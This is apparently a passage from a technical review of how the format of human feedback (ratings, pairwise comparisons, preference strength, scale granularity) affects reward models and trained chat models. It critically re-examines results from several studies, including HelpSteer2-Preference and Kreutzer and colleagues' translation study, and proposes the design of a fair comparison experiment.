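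The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on the real labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which differences were important and which were a matter of style.

| Measure | Plain comparisons | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the response people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
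| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the argument, because the amounts shifted the model's effort from style to substance. But both models were barely better than chance at favouring the preferred response, and slightly worse than chance when the differences were important. Whitfill and Slocum accurately describe the last row as almost 55% more wins, but the increase was 2.1 points.

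The method also assumes that each extra dollar means the same to a labeller whether she is paying $1 or $1,000. That is reasonable for small sums but doubtful for the large sums she might offer to avoid a dangerous medical error. It also assumes that labellers would really pay what they say, but the payments here were hypothetical, and hypothetical payments can differ from real ones. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the error if a labeller doubles all her amounts, but not if she overstates only the serious ones.

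As with ratings, dividing each labeller's scores by their standard deviation is fair only if labellers see similar material. If one labeller sees only pairs with small differences in style, the adjustment inflates those differences, so a project should assign pairs at random.

The hardest assumption to check is that labellers know what an improvement is worth to someone else. A healthy labeller may offer little to have advice about a rare disease corrected, and a labeller who misses the error will offer nothing. The proof requires information about importance, but that information doesn't have to come from labellers. Developers could avoid some of these problems by setting the trade-offs themselves, for example by giving every comparison on a medical prompt ten times the usual weight.

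### Getting strength without asking for it

Several methods estimate preference strength from information that a project may already have, such as how long a labeller takes to respond. In psychology experiments, people tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference. *ResponseRank* tests response time as a measure of strength on MultiPref, along with stated strength and agreement between labellers.

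The method uses only the order of the strengths. With response times, it groups comparisons by labeller and by text length, so that a fast reader's times aren't mixed with a slow reader's, and then ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest. Training encourages the reward model to give the faster choice a wider gap. Let s₁ be the gap for the faster choice and s₂ the gap for the slower one. The loss is the negative logarithm of

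[e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1)] × [e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)]

If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the loss is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, the loss is 1.53, although the reward model still scores both winners higher. With only one comparison in a group, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

In simulations where response times reflected preference strength, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% as much data. The table shows results with real labels on two public tests of whether a reward model rates better responses higher, averaged over 30 training runs.

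| Source of strength | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain comparisons) | 52.6 | 78.4 |
| Agreement between labellers | 55.6 | 80.0 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 | 79.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| Random order | 47.7 | 76.3 |

Using response time to measure strength worked no better than using a random order, and worse than ignoring strength. The correlation between response time and agreement between labellers was only −0.05 overall and −0.08 within a typical labeller's own comparisons, where −1 would mean that faster choices always had more agreement. Response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length, so it mostly reflected reading. MultiPref's recorded times also include judging several separate qualities and explaining the choice. A project that asks only for a choice might get a clearer signal, but reading would still take most of the time for long responses.

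Using labellers' stated preference strength raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The test probably understates the value of this information, because MultiPref records only two strengths, "clear" and "slight". The method ranks preferences of different strengths against each other, but a third of the comparisons had no other of a different strength to be ranked against, so the method used only which response won.

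Agreement helped most, adding 3.0 points on RewardBench 2. The agreement method also matched the plain model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But it used all four labels for each MultiPref pair, while the plain model used only one, so it needed almost three times as many labels.

A project that pays for each label would do better to label new pairs than to collect several labels per pair. Four labels on a quarter of the pairs cost about as much as one label on every pair. With 20% to 30% of the pairs, the agreement method scored between 38 and 41 on RewardBench 2, while the plain model scored 52.6 with all of them. The smaller datasets also meant fewer training steps, which may account for part of that gap. Agreement is therefore a cheap way to estimate how much better one response is only for projects that already collect several labels per pair, for example to check quality.

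Some researchers have a model estimate the strength of each preference. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes how the INF-ORM project had GPT-4o judge the gap between chosen and rejected responses. Pairs got a weight of 10 for "much better", 3 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets the margin from the reward model's own confidence, to avoid the expense of asking people. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), calculated margins improved the reward model when applied to all the data, but helped little on the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences, where the gaps were already large.

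These estimates save labellers' time, but they can repeat a model's mistakes. If a reward model learned from plain comparisons that long responses usually win, it may strongly favour a response only because it is long, and a larger margin would reinforce that error. Whitfill and Slocum object that similar methods still derive the strength of each preference from plain comparisons, so people contribute no new information.

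Their spelling-mistake example also applies to response time and agreement. Labellers would probably choose the correctly spelled response quickly and unanimously, so both signals would indicate a strong preference. To prioritise serious errors, a project could add a yes-or-no question about whether the rejected response could harm someone who followed its advice. A labeller who has just read both responses can answer in a few seconds, if she knows the subject well enough to notice the error.

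## Does the format change the trained model?

The format can change the trained model, but the few studies that follow labels through to a trained model found fairly small effects. None separated the effect of the format from that of everything else that changed with it, such as the training method or the amount of data.

### From 800 translations to a better translator

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) is an early study of the whole process from labelling to trained model, in machine translation. University students judged English translations of German sentences from TED talks. The study used 400 pairs of translations, chosen to differ clearly in quality but not in length. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Another 14 compared them in pairs, choosing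 the better one or "no preference". Both groups judged a quarter of the material twice.

| Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| The same, after standardising each person's ratings | 0.282 | not possible |
| Agreement with their own earlier labels (alpha) | 0.401 | 0.509 |
| Reported ease, from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy) | 4.8 | 5.69 |
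| Reward model's correlation with translation errors | −0.219 | −0.131 |
| Translation quality after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

Students agreed with each other about equally in both formats. Standardising helped the ratings because some students favoured one part of the scale, but it doesn't apply to comparisons because a choice between two translations has no average level to subtract. Students who compared translations were more consistent with themselves by 0.11, but this difference was not statistically significant. Given how much individual students varied, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.26 in favour of comparisons to 0.04 in favour of ratings.

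A later paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020), cites this study as evidence that ratings are more reliable than comparisons, with an alpha of 0.51 compared with 0.39. Those figures exclude the students who contradicted themselves most, leaving eight of the 16 who rated translations and five of the 14 who compared them. In the original study, dropping the translations that people disagreed about most put comparisons slightly ahead, at 0.352 to 0.324. Which format looks more reliable therefore depends on how the researchers clean the data.

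Kreutzer and colleagues next trained a small reward model on each kind of label. The rating model learned to predict the average standardised score by minimising the squared error. The comparison model used the Bradley–Terry model to predict the share of students who preferred each translation. The researchers then scored 1,314 new translations with both reward models and compared the scores with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a professional reference. Good translations need few edits, so a good reward model's scores should have a strong negative correlation with the number of edits. Both correlations were weak, but the rating model's was clearly stronger.

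Noise in the students' comparisons probably doesn't explain that gap. When the researchers replaced the students' labels with ones calculated from an automatic quality score, the correlation was −0.257 for ratings and still −0.131 for comparisons. Clean labels didn't improve the comparison model, so something else limited it. It had only 400 pairs to learn from, while the rating model had 800 scores, and the researchers suspect that both models overfitted. The test may also have put the comparison model at a disadvantage, because it ranked translations of many different sentences in a single list, and Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero.

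The researchers used each reward model to train a translation model by reinforcement learning. They measured the results with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference. The rating model raised BLEU by 1.1 points and the comparison model by 0.8. With the automatically calculated labels, the gains were 1.2 and 0.8. Training directly on reference translations of TED talks could have added up to 7 points.

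Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that more reliable labels produce better reward models and so better translations, but their filtering experiment provides little support for this. Keeping only the eight most consistent raters increased agreement (alpha) from 0.28 to 0.51, but the reward model's correlation improved only from −0.219 to −0.234, and BLEU stayed at 28.1. Filtering the students who compared translations increased alpha from 0.24 to 0.39 but made the reward model slightly worse, perhaps because it left judgements from fewer people. A project that picks the format with the highest agreement may therefore not get the best model.

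The students' labels were also only part of the training data. To prevent overfitting, the researchers drew about four fifths of the training batches from 90,000 other translations with automatic scores. Their main results don't include a reward model trained on those scores alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the students' labels. The models were small by current standards, and judging a translated sentence is quicker and more clear-cut than judging a page of advice. The study is early evidence, mainly that a small set of careful labels can help. Kreutzer and colleagues also describe previous work in which a translation model failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings by users of a shopping site.

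### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Nvidia's researchers ran a much larger test for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Labellers read two chat responses, rated each on the same five attributes as in HelpSteer2, and then compared them on a six-step scale with no option for a tie. This let the researchers train reward models on ratings and graded comparisons of the same responses.

The two kinds of label matched closely in the Nvidia project, where the difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the graded comparison. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, ratings and comparisons disagreed on more than half of the pairs. One reason for the closer match is that the Nvidia researchers had the same people give both labels, one straight after the other, so they could easily keep the labels consistent. The researchers also averaged the three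 most similar labels for each pair, which removed much of the noise.

To train on ratings, they used the squared error again. For graded comparisons, they introduced the scaled Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −m × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r and σ mean the same as in Llama 2's margin loss, and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Multiplying the loss by 3 has the same effect as putting the pair into the training data three times. The margin loss instead subtracts m inside the brackets. The table shows each loss when a labeller marks the chosen response "much better".

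| Chosen score minus rejected score | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The scaled loss is less than half the margin loss when the model already has the order right, but about 50% higher when the model is badly wrong about a clear preference. The researchers think this also makes training more robust, because labellers make fewer mistakes about clear preferences than about slight ones.

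They trained every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on the 2,985 tasks in RewardBench.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then scaled comparisons | 93.7 |
| Scaled comparisons first, then ratings | 92.2 |

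The best model trained on ratings and the best one trained on comparisons practically tied on RewardBench, even though RewardBench tests comparisons and so might have favoured models trained on them. The researchers conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the labels record, including the strength of a preference.

Training on ratings and then on comparisons raised the RewardBench score by 0.7 points over training on ratings alone. The researchers take this as a sign that the two formats contain complementary information, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. If two models give different verdicts on 5% of the tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a gap of 0.7 could be chance. The researchers also tried three learning rates for each method, tested up to four saved versions of each model and reported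 the best score. Choosing the best of that many results can easily add a few tenths of a point by luck.

Two further runs make the gain less certain. When the researchers reversed the order of the two stages, the model did worse than with either format alone, which we wouldn't expect if the formats simply provided complementary information. In the other run, they removed 42 training prompts that shared at least one seven-word sequence with a RewardBench prompt, and the combined model scored 93.3. The researchers raised the score to 94.1 with ExPO, a technique that extends the change in the model's weights between the two stages further in the same direction. They tried more than twenty settings to find how far to extend it.

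Cleaning the data affected the score more than the choice between ratings and comparisons. The combined model scored 93.7 when trained on pairs on which the labellers roughly agreed. Leaving in the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement lowered the score to 92.7. Also using all of the labels, instead of the three most similar for each pair, lowered it to 92.3.

The researchers then trained chat models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using the plain, margin and scaled versions of the loss. These models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 respectively on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, and each score was uncertain by nearly three points. Recording how much better one response was than the other therefore made no measurable difference on that test. The original Llama model scored 55.7, slightly higher than all three.

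The training algorithm made a much larger difference than the rating format did. With the same combined reward model, the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO produced a chat model that scored 58.6, while REINFORCE produced one that scored 85.0. Some of that gap could reflect a preference by the judge for longer responses, since the REINFORCE model's were about a fifth longer. Even so, a team deciding where to spend its effort would probably gain more from testing algorithms than from refining the rating scale.

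### Converting labels is not the same as collecting them

The Nvidia researchers also tried converting helpfulness ratings into comparisons. Using these instead of the real comparisons in the second stage of training lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.9. The model had already been trained on the ratings in the first stage, so using them again as pairs added nothing.

About 27% of pairs in this dataset had equal helpfulness ratings. When labellers had to choose between the responses in these pairs, they still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. Comparisons therefore produced a winner for roughly 12% of all pairs, which converting the ratings would have recorded as ties. The 0.8-point gap between the two models is about as uncertain as the others, but it is in the expected direction.

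The same distinction applies to the number of scale points. Researchers can collapse answers from a 5-point scale into two categories, which shows what a model loses when its developers discard detail. To learn how people behave when the detail isn't available, they have to ask a yes-or-no question in the first place. In the questionnaire studies, Maydeu-Olivares and colleagues asked the same students again with fewer options. Kagrecha and colleagues regrouped answers that people had already given on an 11-point scale.

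The most recent experiment on scale points and trained models also regrouped existing answers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. Participants marked how far they agreed that each response was toxic, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On average, about three people rated each response.

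Ali and colleagues then made two coarser copies of these ratings. The 3-point version merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree". The binary version also dropped every neutral rating. They used DPO to train seven language models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on each version, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1.

Training reduced the models' average toxicity by 0.242 with the 5-point data, 0.225 with the 3-point data and 0.198 with the binary data. The researchers describe the 5-point scale as 22% more effective than the binary one. They report a p-value of 0.014 for the gap between the 5-point and binary data. They report almost the same p-value for the gap between the 5-point and 3-point data, even though that gap is much smaller and they call it marginal. One of the two p-values is probably a misprint.

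DPO needs an accepted and a rejected response to the same prompt, and Ali and colleagues accepted whichever response participants had rated better. The training loss doesn't depend on how far apart the ratings were, so a pair rated "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" counts the same as a pair rated "neutral" and "agree". A finer scale can therefore help only by turning ties into extra pairs. If the researchers matched the ratings in the same way each time, every pair in the binary data was also in the 5-point data, with the same winner, so the experiment compared the 5-point dataset with a smaller subset of it.

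The binary part could be much smaller. If people's ratings were spread evenly over the five options, two random ratings would differ 80% of the time on the 5-point scale and 64% of the time on the 3-point scale. The binary version requires two non-neutral ratings on opposite sides, which would happen 32% of the time. The binary models would then have had 40% as many pairs as the 5-point models, yet they achieved 82% of the reduction in toxicity. Ali and colleagues' description of their method doesn't give the number of pairs for each version, so it is impossible to tell whether the missing pairs explain the whole difference.

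Another of their experiments suggests that the amount of data mattered. Training only on responses whose raters all agreed reduced toxicity by just 0.039. Raters had disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so this rule discarded most of the data.

It is also unclear how the researchers matched ratings from different people. Each participant judged five responses drawn at random from the whole set, so hardly anyone would have rated two responses to the same prompt. One response in a pair may sometimes have been accepted over the other only because a more lenient person rated it. Men, for example, gave lower toxicity ratings than women. This problem is worst for pairs one step apart on the 5-point scale, many of which disappear when the scale is collapsed.

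Participants might also have answered differently if their only options had been "toxic" and "not toxic". Those who chose "neutral" would have had to pick a side, and some who chose "agree" might have hesitated to call a response toxic outright. The collapsed labels may have been better than real yes-or-no answers because, as with ties in comparisons, dropping the middle labels can lose less information than forcing everyone to choose. But yes-or-no answers would have kept every response in the training data.

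The researchers acknowledge that converting the ratings may not preserve their meaning, and recommend that future studies collect ratings on each scale directly. For now, their results support the narrower conclusion that a developer who already has 5-point ratings shouldn't reduce them to yes or no before training.

How the developer combines several people's ratings may matter even more. With the 5-point data, averaging each response's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, while taking the most common rating reduced it by 0.158. This difference is larger than the one between the 5-point and binary scales, even though both methods produced one label per response. With about three raters and five options, ratings often tied for most common, and the researchers broke these ties at random.

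### What a fair test would look like

To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would have to assign labellers to formats at random, pay every group for the same amount of time, show everyone the same responses, match the training methods and evaluate the trained models in more than one format.

Random assignment needs enough people for their individual differences to average out. In Kreutzer and colleagues' study, the consistency of individual students varied with a standard deviation of about 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two formats, a study would need

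2 × (2.8 × 0.2 / 0.1)² ≈ 63

people in each group, about four times as many as they had. The 2.8 is the standard multiplier for an 80% chance of detection at the usual level of significance.

If labellers using each format are paid for the same amount of time, the faster format produces more labelled pairs. Suppose each labeller works for five hours on 300-word responses. At 155 seconds per comparison and 160 seconds per pair of ratings, 63 people would compare about 7,300 pairs, and another 63 would rate about 7,100. Both totals are close to the 7,118 pairs in the final *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset, so an experiment of this size, which would take about 630 hours of paid work, is realistic. The researchers could also cut both datasets to the same number of pairs to check whether any advantage comes from better labels or only from having more of them.

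Both groups of labellers should see the same pairs, with similar instructions. In the Nvidia project, labellers had to prefer the shorter of two responses if they considered them otherwise tied. A reward model trained on those choices would learn a slight preference for brevity that came from the guidelines. If the guidelines for ratings didn't mention length, the researchers could mistake that preference for an effect of the format.

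A third group of labellers could rate both responses side by side. If their labels resembled those from the comparisons, seeing the second response would explain any difference between comparisons and separate ratings. If their labels resembled the separate ratings, having to choose would explain it.

Matching the training method is harder, because a squared error needs a number and a comparison doesn't provide one. Researchers could convert the ratings into comparisons, but that throws away part of what they are testing. A better solution is to use the same reward model for both and change only the last step, which turns its scores into predicted labels. For comparisons, that step would be the Bradley–Terry formula. For ratings, it could be

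P(rating of k or higher) = σ(r − t_k)

where t_k is a threshold that the model learns for each point on the scale. If a response scores 2.0 and the threshold for a 4 is 1.0, the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller gives it at least a 4. Statisticians call this ordinal logistic regression. The model could also learn separate thresholds for each labeller, which would allow for differences in strictness.

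Developers will also want to know how each format performs with the loss that suits it best. Researchers should give each format the same number of tuning attempts, using data separate from the final test set. Smaller differences take more test pairs to detect. If two reward models rank 5% of the test pairs differently, about 2,000 pairs are enough to detect a one-point difference in accuracy, but a difference of 0.3 points takes about 22,000.

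The final evaluation should have new labellers judge the trained chat models' responses, with some rating them and others comparing them. It should also include prompts with checkable answers, such as how to store bread. A model that wins only when labellers compare responses may have learned to produce what stands out in comparisons. If it also gives fewer wrong answers, the labels have improved something that matters to users.

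The table shows how the three main studies measure up.

| Condition | Kreutzer and colleagues | *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to formats | Separate groups, but assignment not described | No, the same people used both formats, ratings first | No, everyone used the 5-point scale |
| Equal paid time | Not reported | Not reported | Not tested |
| Same responses | Yes | Yes, apart from pairs dropped in cleaning | Same pool, but without neutral ratings in the binary data |
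| Matched training method | Same type of model, different losses | Same starting model, different losses and numbers of passes | Yes, DPO throughout |
| Evaluation in more than one format | No, automatic measures only | No, reward models faced only pairs | No, one toxicity score |

Other experiments met conditions that these three did not. White and colleagues gave each participant half an hour with each format, in random order. Bansal and colleagues tested their models with both ratings and comparisons, although the reward models were trained on GPT-3.5's labels.

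The Nvidia project would be the easiest to extend. Its labellers always rated the two responses before comparing them, so their ratings may have shaped their choices. A new group could compare the same pairs without rating them first. If a reward model trained on the new group's choices also matched the one trained on ratings, the near-tie between the two formats would be much more convincing.
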